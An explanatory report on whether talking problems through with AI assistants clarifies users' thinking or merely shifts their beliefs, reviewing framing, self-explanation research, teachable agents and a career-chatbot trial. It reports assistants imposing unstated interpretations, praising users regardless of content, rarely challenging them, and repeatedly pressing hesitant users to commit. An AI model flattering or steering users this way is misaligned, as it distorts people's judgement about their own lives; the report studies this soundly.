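# How talking a problem through with an AI assistant changes what people think

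## What happens in the conversation, and how its effects are measured

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program, built on a large language model, that replies to messages in ordinary language. In 2025 more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and most of their messages were requests for information or practical guidance (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*). Some of that guidance comes through longer conversations. A person explains a problem at work, a plan or a political belief, the assistant rephrases it, asks about it, explains something or argues the other side, and the person continues from there. This report calls such a conversation an explanation-style dialogue.

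Such a dialogue can bring clarification, meaning that the user's own understanding of the problem improves. Signs of clarification include better answers, mistakes the user finds, and confidence that better matches accuracy. The dialogue can also bring a belief shift, meaning a change in what the user thinks is true or right between the start and end of the conversation, whether or not the change is an improvement. The two often occur together, since someone who spots an error in their own reasoning has usually changed a belief as well. But people can also change a belief without understanding anything better, and much of the difficulty in this research is telling whether a user has gained understanding or only changed a belief.

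### The steps of the exchange

The user starts by describing the problem. This can help even before the assistant replies, because explaining something step by step, even to oneself (which psychologists call self-explanation), can expose gaps in understanding. The description also limits the rest of the conversation, because the assistant has only the user's account to work from.

Next, the assistant restates what the user said in its own words. People also do this in conversation to show that they have understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, split each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, where one person says something, and an acceptance, where the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then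 does she answer no. They fixed a small problem in understanding before moving on, and they needed to understand each other only well enough for their purpose at the time. A restatement is good evidence of understanding because the first speaker can compare it with what they meant. Language models seem to check understanding less than people do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that models tend to carry on as though they and the user already understood each other.

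The assistant then asks, explains or argues, usually combining these. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of a reflection agent, a chatbot that asks questions to help people think about their own lives or choices. This one discussed careers and ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The study looked for nine kinds of move, including open questions, restatement, praise, challenge, advice and demands that the user settle on one option. The average turn contained 2.8 of them. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 84% of the agent's turns restated or interpreted what the person had said, and 1.2% challenged it. So the user often gets a restatement together with a question that may assume the restatement is correct.

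The user then confirms the assistant's version, corrects it, adds to it or changes their mind. Confirming is the easy option. *Formulations in first encounters* (Hak and de Boer, 1996) summarises an analysis of human conversation by Heritage and Watson, who found that a restatement preserves part of what someone said, deletes part and transforms part. The original speakers overwhelmingly prefer to accept a restatement rather than reject it, partly because a rejection may imply that the listener was not following. Nepal and colleagues point to decades of experiments in which people were polite to computers too, even though they may owe a machine no such courtesy. Whatever the user leaves uncorrected is then used in the next round of the conversation.

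### One complaint, restated twice

Suppose a user writes, "My manager keeps giving me the dull tasks, and I'm thinking of quitting." One assistant replies, "Your manager has been giving you dull work, and you're considering leaving." Another replies, "It sounds like your manager doesn't value you, and you're ready to move on."

Many people would agree with either. But the second adds a cause the user never gave (the manager does not value them) and a decision the user had not made (they are ready to leave), and it leaves out the tasks.

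The difference affects what comes easily to mind next. The first version leads naturally to questions about the work, such as which tasks are involved, how long this has been going on, whether everyone on the team gets them, and whether the user has asked for something else. Requesting different work, transferring, and simply waiting all remain obvious options. The second version prompts the user to search their memory for other slights, and there will usually be some. It also changes the practical question to when and how to resign. A user who answers "yes, I suppose so" has now agreed to two claims, and the assistant's next reply can build on both.

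This is framing, the choice of which facts, causes and options to put forward in a description. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. The second restatement does at least the last three in under fifteen words. Entman also stressed that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. His best-known illustration comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. Only the presentation of the facts changed in that experiment, whereas the second restatement of the job complaint also adds a claim that might be false.

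Counsellors distinguish between simple and complex reflections. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) defines a simple reflection as one that repeats or lightly rephrases what the client said, and a complex reflection as one that adds depth or new meaning. *Move by Move* (2026), a study of how language models conduct therapy, counts a reply as interpretation rather than as showing understanding if it supplies a causal explanation the client had not offered. In ordinary talk, it is easy to move from showing understanding to interpreting. Antaki, Barnes and Leudar (2005), in *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy*, transcribed a session in which a therapist asked a client what had set off his hallucinations. He said he did not know. A few lines later the therapist asked whether he was saying it was the argument with his father, and he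 answered that yes, he would think so. The client seems to have mentioned the argument himself earlier, but it was the therapist who proposed it as the cause.

The added meaning may still be right. The client's father may well have been the trigger, and the user's manager may think little of them. If the user had spent weeks avoiding that thought, hearing it said could clarify more than anything else in the conversation. But one sentence about dull tasks isn't enough to establish what the manager thinks, and assistants have tended to choose an interpretation in such cases anyway. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three models 24 ambiguous social situations, including one where a supervisor had turned cold for no stated reason. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the uncertainty unresolved, and all 18 replies about workplaces gave advice that assumed one interpretation.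 The models date from March 2025 and a single author coded the replies, so the exact rate deserves little weight.

One conversation can easily produce both effects. While answering a question about when the dull tasks began, the user might realise that the tasks started the week a colleague went on leave, which is clarification. The same user might end the conversation more convinced that the manager does not value them, because that phrase was in every reply. This is a belief shift, and it happens even though the colleague's leave could explain the dull tasks.

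### Measuring a change

To measure whether a conversation changed what people think, researchers ask them to rate a statement before and after it. For example, people might rate "My manager does not value my work" from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A rise from 50 to 64 may not be an effect of the conversation. Rating the same statement twice makes people think about it, and half an hour spent dwelling on their job can change their rating considerably even without a chatbot.

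Studies therefore use a control group, whose participants skip the conversation under study or have an unrelated one. The researchers assign participants to groups at random, so that the angriest employees do not all end up in the same group. In *Pretest-posttest designs and measurement of change*, Dimitrov and Rumrill (2003) call this the randomised control-group design, in which everything except the treatment is the same for both groups. Here are some invented results, with a control group that chatted to the assistant about films.

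| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked about the job | 50 | 64 | +14 |
| Talked about films | 50 | 54 | +4 |

The effect is the change in the treated group minus the change in the control group:

effect = (64 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 10 points

Other experiments use other scales, so researchers often convert points into standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If the starting scores in this example have a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5 standard deviations.

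*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this design with people who believed a conspiracy theory. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points among those who argued the theory through with an AI and by 1.4 points among those who talked to it about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The difference is 13.2 points. The control group was especially useful because the experiment included only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher. People selected for high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, even without any intervention (statisticians call this regression to the mean). Belief fell by only 1.4 points in the control group, so regression to the mean could explain at most that much of the 14.6-point fall.

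Effects reported in standard deviations need careful reading because they depend on how much participants' starting scores vary. In the same experiment, Costello and colleagues report an effect of 0.88 standard deviations, which is very large for a short conversation. But the experiment admitted only believers, so starting scores were all in the top half of the scale, with a standard deviation of roughly 15 points. In a population with a standard deviation of 25, the same 13.2-point effect would be 0.53 standard deviations.

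Participants rated a one-sentence AI summary of their belief. If the summary included the particular evidence someone had cited, a lower rating might mean only that the person had given up that piece of evidence. Costello and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by having the model leave such details out of the summaries for one group, and belief fell no less in that group.

Comparison with a control group that talks about films shows the effect of the whole conversation about the job, but not which step caused it. To find that out, researchers need groups whose conversations differ in only one way. For example, one group could get the plain restatement and the other the version with the added cause. If the first group's views moved by 5 points and the second's by 14, the added cause would account for the 9-point difference.

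*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) tracks which side a person takes separately from how strongly they hold it, because someone who moves from 55 to 95 stays on the same side but holds the view much more strongly. A person's reasons can also change while their choice stays the same, which a before-and-after rating of the choice would miss. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) compares what people wrote before and after talking to a chatbot. One justification was based only on modernisation before the conversation, and on both modernisation and pragmatism afterwards.

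### Telling learning from influence

Suppose the user with the dull tasks believes that their contract requires two weeks' notice, but the assistant says four and the user switches to four. Their belief has changed by the same amount whether they have learned something useful, because the contract does require four weeks, or the assistant has talked them out of a correct belief.

Two common measures record only this movement toward the AI's answer. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move toward it, so someone who starts at 40, is told 70 and ends at 55 has moved half the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures describe how people rely on an AI, and that it is harder to tell whether they were right to. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees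 and Papangelis, 2026) calls it over-reliance when people accept incorrect advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. In an experiment on used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who overrode it at random would have rejected good advice about three times as often as bad. Participants also followed the AI more when they saw that its separate readings of the photos and the specifications agreed, although agreement made the advice no more likely to be right.

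The first extra measure is accuracy, for questions that have a correct answer. Accuracy can mislead, because a person who copies a reliable assistant will score well but may understand nothing. To test clarification, researchers should therefore ask people new questions that they must answer without the assistant.

A second measure compares confidence with accuracy. Someone who gets six answers in ten right but is, on average, 80% sure of their answers is overconfident by 20 points. If a conversation lowers their confidence to 65% without changing any answers, it has still helped them, because they are now overconfident by only 5 points. If it raises their confidence to 95% instead, they are surer but no more accurate.

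The third measure is whether the change persists. Researchers ask the same questions again days or weeks later, to rule out a passing wish to go along with the assistant. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the shifts in moral judgement were still present after 14 days. A lasting shift is not necessarily an improvement, and many moral questions have no established correct answer to judge it against.

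The most informative measure may be what people do when the assistant is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by whether the person's first answer was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the person then changed their answer. People who can judge advice should change their answers often when it is good and seldom when it is bad. Jones and colleagues tested something close to this with questions on physics, probability and logic, using assistants instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently correct assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the experiments found no reliable advantage for the correct assistant.

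The job complaint is harder to assess than any of these because nobody can mark an answer to "should I quit?" as right or wrong. Researchers can still check parts of it, such as what the contract says, whether colleagues get the same tasks, and whether the user can separate what the manager did from guesses about what the manager thinks. On the rest, they can report that people's views changed and in which direction, but they would need more evidence to conclude that the conversation clarified people's thinking.

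### Conversation records and experiments

Records of real conversations show what people bring to an assistant unprompted, how often it restates, praises or challenges, and how an exchange develops over weeks, but they are poor evidence of causes. Nepal and colleagues had unusually good transcripts, from a randomised trial that compared the career chatbot with a written survey asking nearly the same questions. The chatbot group ended less committed to their career plans, and because people were assigned at random, the chatbot is a credible cause. Within the chatbot group, the people it pressed most often to decide ended with the most doubt. But the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, so growing doubt may have caused the pressing as well as resulted from it. The analysis adjusted for how doubtful people were at the outset, but this removes only part of the problem.

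Experiments are good at showing whether a conversation causes people to change their minds, but they are less good at reproducing ordinary use. The researcher usually picks the topic, instructs the assistant to persuade and ends the conversation after a few minutes. Participants are often using the assistant for the first time, whereas regular users have talked with it before. Jones and colleagues point out that this could lead experiments to understate or overstate the assistant's influence, because people may come to trust a familiar assistant more or may learn where it tends to go wrong.

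## Putting a problem into words

Before sending a message to an assistant, a user has to decide what the problem is, which details belong to it and where to begin explaining it. Sometimes that is enough to solve the problem. Any benefit the user gets before the assistant replies comes from their own explaining. If an experiment compared a chatbot conversation with no activity at all, the chatbot's measured effect would include that benefit.

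### How explaining can help

The user whose manager keeps giving them dull tasks can leave the complaint vague as long as they only brood on it. To explain it to a reader who has never seen the office, they have to select what matters (the tasks, probably, but not the broken coffee machine) and put it in some order. Writing events down by date may help them notice the link between the dull tasks and the colleague's leave before any assistant asks when the tasks began.

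Writing also exposes steps that people skip in thought. The user who thinks "I get the dull work, so I should quit" is assuming that the manager chose them deliberately and that the work will stay dull. When they try to write those assumptions down, they may notice that they don't know how long the dull work will last. They could then find out when the colleague returns, and perhaps change their conclusion. If they don't find out, they will be less certain but know no more about the job.

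In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) asked American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14, to explain a textbook passage on the circulatory system one sentence at a time. One boy at first believed that blood travels from the heart to the lungs and then straight to the rest of the body. After reading that oxygenated blood returns from the lungs to the heart, he said in his own words that the blood had to go back to the heart first and get pumped a second time. This contradicted one step in his picture of the system, and he could correct that step without changing the others.

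Explaining everything at once can hide a conflict like this. Chi and colleagues describe another researcher's recording of a student who had read about blood clots. When asked how a cut heals, he gave the textbook account, in which platelets form a scab. But when asked for his own theory, he said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Each account was complete, and he could recite the new one without giving up the old. Chi and colleagues concluded that small, partial explanations are better at repairing mistakes, and they suspected that summarising would help less. If this also holds for conversations with an AI assistant, a user may learn more from working through a problem step by step than from summarising it.

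### A bug explained to a duck

Programmers have long used a version of this technique called rubber duck debugging, in which they explain a faulty program aloud, line by line, to a toy duck. The name comes from a story in *The Pragmatic Programmer*, a book about software development.

Suppose a programmer has written a short Python function to average customers' ratings out of ten. It should ignore blank answers, which Python records as `None`.

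```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    total = 0
    for r in ratings:
        if r is not None:
            total = total + r
    return total / len(ratings)
```

Given the ratings 8, blank and 10, the function returns 6, which is lower than any rating a customer gave. The correct average is 9. The programmer has reread the code several times without finding the mistake, so they explain it to the duck.

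| Code | What the programmer says | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | "I start the total at zero." | Sets the total to 0 |
| `for r in ratings:` | "I take the ratings one by one." | Takes 8, then the blank, then 10 |
| `if r is not None:` | "If someone left it blank, I skip them." | Skips the blank |
| `total = total + r` | "Otherwise I add their rating." | Brings the total to 18 |
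| `return total / len(ratings)` | "I divide by the number of people who answered." | Divides 18 by 3, the length of the whole list |

The code matches the programmer's intention in every row but the last. The programmer says "people who answered", but `len(ratings)` counts everyone on the list, including the customer who left a blank. A programmer reading silently can easily think "divide by the number" and move on. Saying the line aloud as a full sentence requires saying which number, which the programmer can then check against the code. The fix is to count the answers inside the loop and divide by that count.

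The duck is less useful for cases the programmer hasn't thought of. If every customer leaves the question blank, the repaired function will try to divide by zero and crash. Nothing in the programmer's explanation points to this problem, but a colleague could have found it by asking what happens when nobody answers.

### What the self-explanation studies found

Psychologists have mostly studied explaining in students who are trying to learn something. Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self explanations*, recorded eight college students talking as they studied worked examples in mechanics. The examples showed each step of a solution but often didn't give the reason for that step. The four students who did best on a later problem-solving test averaged 82% and had produced about 15 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had produced about three.

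Because the eight students explained as much or as little as they liked, this result could mean that explaining helps or that good students explain more. The 1994 study with the circulatory system addressed this by asking 14 students to explain each of 101 sentences after reading it, while 10 others read the passage twice. Scores improved by 32% among the explainers and 22% among the rereaders. On the harder questions, which required students to work out things the text never stated, the improvements were 22.6% and 12.5%. By the end, eight of the 14 explainers could describe the route of the blood fully and correctly, compared with two of the nine rereaders who had not known it at the start.

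Chi and colleagues intended the second reading to take as long as the explaining, but the explainers averaged two hours and five minutes with the text and the rereaders one hour and six minutes. The explainers also had an experimenter beside them who asked about the function of each part of the system and followed up vague answers with questions such as "What do you mean?" This gave them some of the help that a good conversation partner provides, and the study can't show how much of the gain came from explaining alone.

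Later experiments give a firmer estimate. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, covering 69 comparisons and 5,917 people. Bisra and colleagues first published it in a journal article in 2018. Students prompted to explain material to themselves scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than unprompted students (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted student did better than about 71% of the unprompted students.

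The size of the benefit depends on what the other students were doing:

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 69 | 0.55 |
| Other group received no extra explanation | 41 | 0.67 |
| Other group received a ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 |
| Both groups spent equal time | 5 | 0.41 |

The effect is smaller but still clear in studies that gave each group equal time, which answers the obvious objection to the 1994 experiment. But those studies included only 291 people, and most researchers did not report how long each group took. Bisra also describes an experiment on children's mathematics in which extra practice problems that took the same time worked about as well as explaining.

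The comparison with ready-made explanations may be the most relevant to people using an AI assistant, because assistants usually provide such explanations. On average, students learned more by producing an explanation than by reading one, but results varied between experiments. In one that Bisra describes, students who read explanations were better at drawing inferences. In another, reading and producing explanations worked equally well, and students did best when they wrote their own explanation and then compared it with a supplied one. A user can do the same by writing down their own explanation before asking for the assistant's.

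Most of the students in Bisra's meta-analysis wrote their explanations and only a few spoke them, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Typing to an assistant is closer to what those students did than talking to a rubber duck is. But the meta-analysis excluded studies in which people explained to someone else, so its figure of 0.55 doesn't directly apply to explaining to a listener.

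### Finding out how little one understands

Explaining can also change people's opinion of their own knowledge. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for how things work than for simple facts or the plots of films, where people have a better idea of what they could recite.

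In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) described ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and added that professional scientists may not be so different. People who lower an inflated rating of how well they understand zips may understand them no better than before, but they have a reason to look up how one works before taking it apart.

In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain in detail how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards people rated their understanding lower, and their positions on the policies became more moderate. Other participants listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy, and their positions did not become more moderate. Fernbach's team suggested that this was because people can give reasons based on their values or on things they have heard,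 without having to say how a policy leads to its results.

The effect on political views has not replicated well. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments in three preregistered studies. Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate. This makes sense if people base their positions on something other than how the policy works. Someone who opposes a carbon market because they think it's unfair to poorer households may find that they can't explain how permits are traded and still have no reason to change their mind. In this report's terms, the replications found signs of clarification without a belief shift.

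The difference between giving reasons and explaining a mechanism also applies to the job complaint. A user who lists reasons for quitting may just rehearse a decision they have already made. If they instead write out how quitting would go, month by month, they have to say when the last salary arrives, how long their savings would last and who would give a reference. The month-by-month account seems more likely to expose a gap, although the policy experiments did not test decisions about people's own lives.

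### Does a listener matter?

A rubber duck can't understand anything, so the method's reputation suggests that a listener needs to do very little. In *Robot Duck Debugging*, Parreira, Gillet and Leite (2023) tested whether a more attentive listener would do better. They asked 101 people to think aloud while solving problems, and told them all that their listener knew nothing about the solutions. Some talked to a giant rubber duck, and others to a robot with a human-like face that nodded and made sounds such as "hmm". The robot responded to the sound of the speaker's voice, not the meaning of the words, and timed its responses using either a fixed rule or a model trained on recorded conversations.

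The robot made no detectable difference among the 90 people left in the analysis after 11 were excluded because of technical problems. People talked about as much to the duck as to the robot. On a seven-minute logic quiz, they answered an average of 8.4 questions with the duck and 8.9 and 8.6 with the two versions of the robot. Neither the number of correct answers nor people's ratings of the effort involved differed reliably.

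These results don't show much about whether talking helps, because no group worked in silence. Parreira and colleagues had about 30 people per group, so they could also have failed to detect a modest benefit. Participants spent most of their time looking at the tablet that displayed the problems, so they may have missed many of the nods. Still, *Robot Duck Debugging* is evidence against the idea that a few signs of attention are enough to improve someone's thinking.

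Thinking aloud also differs from self-explanation, a distinction Bisra takes from Chi. People who think aloud report whatever passes through their minds, while people who self-explain try to make sense of something. For example, "Now I'm looking at the third option" is thinking aloud, and "the third option must be wrong, because it would make both statements true" is self-explanation. Self-explanation is more useful, but a robot that nods at both gives the speaker no reason to prefer it.

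Expecting to teach may supply that reason. In 2013 Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer had students study a lesson on the Doppler effect, the change in pitch as a siren passes. Some prepared to teach the lesson, and some of those then gave a lecture on it to a video camera. Preparing to teach helped on an immediate test, but on a later test the students who had given the lecture had the advantage. They got no feedback while lecturing to the camera, so the benefit must have come from preparing and explaining the material for an audience.

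Who does the explaining seems to matter in groups as well. Chi and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies of students learning mathematics and computing together. Students who gave detailed explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving them rarely went with higher achievement. The students who explained most may have been the strongest to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

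### Teaching an AI pupil

Developers can now instruct a language model to act like a beginner, so that a student can explain a subject to it and get replies. Researchers often call such a model a teachable agent. Several small trials have tested this approach, and their results are promising but hard to interpret.

Jin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains*, gave Chinese university students two days of music theory lessons and then an hour to analyse a movement of a Mozart piano sonata. Sixteen students discussed it with an AI pupil that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Twelve worked alone with the course materials and recorded lectures. The students with the AI pupil averaged 57.3 on the final test, compared with 50.1 for the others, and reported less mental effort. After adjusting for differences in starting scores, Jin and colleagues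 put the gap at 12.7 points, but the spread of scores they report allows an adjusted gap of at most about 9.6. Four other students had left the group that worked alone, which could also have altered the comparison.

Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from teaching. In an example from the trial, the supposed beginner lists the notes in the pianist's right hand and asks which chord they form. It then asks about the bass note, which leads the student towards the correct analysis. A real beginner would be unlikely to pick out the useful notes so reliably. The student is therefore receiving informed hints as well as explaining. The students who worked alone had no conversation at all. To separate the effect of explaining from the effect of the hints, researchers would need another group in which the same model acted openly as a tutor.

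Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025), in *Chrysalis*, came close to that comparison. They had 36 computer science students teach one topic to a GPT-4o pupil and learn another from a GPT-4o tutor. The students wrote a median of 565 words per conversation when teaching and 284 when being tutored. The quiz was too easy to show which method taught more, because the median score was ten out of ten for both topics.

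The study did find a possible drawback of playing the teacher. Students acknowledged a limit to their understanding or showed openness to correction in about 24% of their messages to the tutor but only 10% of their messages to the pupil, as classified by a language model. Arun and colleagues suggest that people find it more acceptable to be unsure when they are the learner. Someone teaching a beginner may therefore notice a gap in their own understanding and not mention it. However, every student taught the pupil before working with the tutor, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the difference.

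In *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI*, Uchida, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) had ten university students study English words they had got wrong on a test. For some words, the students corrected a faulty sentence and spent three minutes explaining the correction to an AI pupil. They studied other words without the pupil. The two methods gave similar results straight afterwards, but after three and seven days the students tended to remember more of the words they had explained. One student did far worse with the pupil and found it stressful. Several noticed that it kept asking the same questions. Because only ten students took part, a larger trial could easily give different results.

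All these pupils have the same weakness, because the model behind them can already produce the answer. Instructing it to act like a beginner changes what it writes but does not remove that ability, and over a long conversation it can slip into expert explanations. Arun and colleagues saw their pupil abandon its role in one case. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) warn that when this happens, learners may stop explaining and checking, and accept the pupil's answers. They are then using the pupil as an ordinary assistant and reading explanations they were supposed to produce.

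Song and colleagues propose weakening the model so that it really lacks the knowledge it is being taught. They used a technique called machine unlearning to train a small language model towards wrong answers on selected questions about Python while trying to preserve its other abilities. Its accuracy on test questions fell from about 85% to below 50% once they had removed enough knowledge. An AI coach then taught the weakened model, which recovered part of what it had lost. No people took part in those lessons, so it is still unknown whether human teachers would give better explanations to such a pupil.

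### Solving a problem of one's own

Nearly all this evidence concerns set material, such as a biology text or a list of English words. Someone who brings their own problem to an assistant has no such material to check their thinking against.

In Chi and colleagues' studies, about a quarter of the students' self-explanations were incorrect, yet making them did not seem to harm learning. One possible reason is that a student who explained something wrongly would often soon read a correct sentence in the textbook that contradicted the mistake. A programmer can similarly check an explanation by running the function again to see whether it returns 9. The user with the dull tasks has no such check. If they wrongly write that the manager doesn't value them, they also write the next sentence, which may well build on the mistake. Writing a clear, well-ordered account of a false belief could even make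 them surer of it.

Few studies test this directly. The robot experiment used a logic quiz and a standard exercise in which people imagine a crash on the moon and rank 15 items by their value for survival. The analysis of the moon exercise covered how long people took but not how good their rankings were. Despite its title, the study included no debugging, which Parreira and colleagues suggest for future work. Nepal and colleagues' trial concerned people's own careers, but it compared a chatbot with a written survey, so both groups put their plans into words. A study that Chi and colleagues mention comes somewhat closer. Trainee teachers had to justify their own decisions about how to design a course, and explaining those decisions improved their understanding of the course materials. The researchers found this by accident while testing a piece of software.

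Most prompts in Bisra's meta-analysis had students explain a concept or justify an answer. In three studies, students explained their own planning or performance, which is closer to what people do when they describe a problem of their own. These prompts had the smallest effect of any type, 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. This gives some reason for caution, but three studies are too few to be conclusive, and like the others, they measured how well students learned set material.

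A better test would recruit people with a real problem and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would write the problem out as if for an assistant, another would spend the same time thinking about it in silence, and the third would do something unrelated. Before anyone saw a reply, the researchers would check whether people had found new facts to look up, new options or mistakes in their first account. Without such a study, there is no good estimate of how often writing a problem out helps, though it is reasonable to think it helps some people with some problems.

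An explanation that doesn't help the person writing it can still help the assistant. *ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tested AI tutors that respond to learners' explanations of single lines of code with a question instead of the answer. Another language model rated the tutors' replies an average of 4.5 out of five when the tutors could see the learner's explanation, and 2.8 when the researchers hid it. A wrong explanation often shows exactly what the learner has misunderstood, which a tutor that sees only the code has to guess. The ratings measure the quality of the replies, not what anyone learned from them.

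## What the assistant's questions and explanations add

Writing a problem out can help before any reply arrives. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that does the same writing but gets no reply to find out what the replies add. Few studies include one, and the most useful of these is the trial that compared the career chatbot with a written survey.

### A career chatbot against a written survey

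Serena Soh, Subigya Nepal and colleagues reported the trial in *Change in Adaptive Identity Processes and Well-Being* (2026). The trial was part of a wider project in which Soh asked whether AI agents could help many more young adults find career goals that suit them.

The programme lasted ten days. After an opening questionnaire, people filled in short daily surveys for four days, which gave a baseline for their mood and sense of direction. They then did one career activity a day for four days. They chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, turned the strategy into three steps with dates, and imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. They filled in a closing questionnaire at the end and another a month later.

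The researchers randomly assigned people to do these activities in conversation with GPT-4o or in the survey. The survey had a fixed series of open questions and a prompt for a short summary at the end of each activity. The chatbot covered the same topics in the same order, but it could respond to what people wrote.

Soh's team ran the trial twice in the United States. The first run, in May and June 2025, had 165 university and community college students. Students found the chatbot repetitive, so the team rewrote its instructions before the second run. For that run, in autumn 2025, the team recruited 277 people with an average age of about 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 224 finished. The team found statistically significant differences between the groups only in the second run.

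People in the second run wrote almost the same amount in both conditions, about 1,430 words with the chatbot and 1,440 in the survey. Extra writing therefore can't explain the differences. The daily surveys suggested that the programme helped in both formats, but by the end the chatbot group felt slightly less settled. Nepal and colleagues list the main differences:

| Measure | Chatbot group compared with survey group |
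|---|---|
| Exploring a choice in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Making career commitments | −0.07 |
| Sense of meaning and purpose | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a broad range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

These are standardised regression coefficients, where zero means no difference, and all of them are small. Depending on how the analysis coded the two groups, a coefficient of 0.07 means a gap of between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, the average person in the chatbot group would be less committed than about 53% to 56% of the survey group, a difference probably too small to notice in a friend. The result is still surprising, because people who use chatbots for reflection usually say the conversations make them think more deeply, and a survey costs almost nothing to run.

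### What the chatbot did in its turns

To look for a cause, Nepal and colleagues analysed all 17,930 turns of the conversations. Two people labelled a sample by hand, and language models whose labels agreed well with theirs labelled the rest. The chatbot often restated what people said and rarely challenged them, and in the second run it praised or reassured them in 52% of its turns. Without brief openers such as "Great", that figure falls to about a third. A challenge meant raising a doubt or counterpoint that the person had not raised, and more than half of the participants finished all four activities without receiving one.

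In the second run, the chatbot had instructions not to be overly agreeable and to ask "gently challenging" questions. Its instructions in the first run did not mention challenging anyone. It challenged people in 1.1% of its turns in the first run and 1.2% in the second, so the added instruction seems to have made no difference. The human coders often disagreed about which turns were challenges, but they agreed that the great majority were not.

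This limits what the trial can show. A friend who doubts your plan and explains why might clarify it a great deal, but the chatbot hardly ever did this. Its most common reply restated what the person had said, offered praise and asked an open question. The praise depended little on what people had said. The chatbot gave it about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words, and about two thirds of the time when they had just committed to something.

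There are some signs that the questions prompted useful thought. In the trial, the chatbot group used slightly more language associated with insight (a coefficient of 0.14), although counting words can't show that an insight was new or correct. Nepal and colleagues also found that people drew a conclusion about themselves from their experience in 14.6% of their turns on the first day, when the questions were about their own past, but in only 2.8% on the planning days. The topic of a question may matter more than whether a chatbot asks it.

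People also sounded surer of their plans at the end of a session than at the beginning. On a five-point scale, the average firmness of their wording rose from 4.11 in their first turns to 4.32 in their last. The conversations seemed to be making people more certain, yet the chatbot group reported slightly more doubt in the questionnaire at the end of the programme.

### Asking again when people hesitate

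Asking people to decide was the only chatbot behaviour associated with more doubt. The programme required people to choose a goal, an obstacle, a strategy and a set of steps, and in the second run the chatbot asked for such decisions about ten times per person. The survey asked for each decision once and accepted any answer, whereas the chatbot almost always asked again if the answer was not a decision.

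In one exchange, the chatbot asked a participant whether seeking advice or applying widely was the better way to find a higher-paid job. The participant wanted to do both. The chatbot agreed that this made sense and asked which they would realistically try first. They guessed that they would seek advice, maybe the following week.

People avoided choosing in about 15% of their answers to such requests. After the chatbot asked again, just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than any others (an average of 3.8 on the five-point scale). Nearly half of all the requests included praise, which could make one option look like the right answer.

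By asking the user with the dull tasks "When did this start?", the assistant could bring out a fact that changes how they see the problem. If it asks for a decision, such as "So will you stay or go?", a user who answers when asked a second time may only want to move the conversation along.

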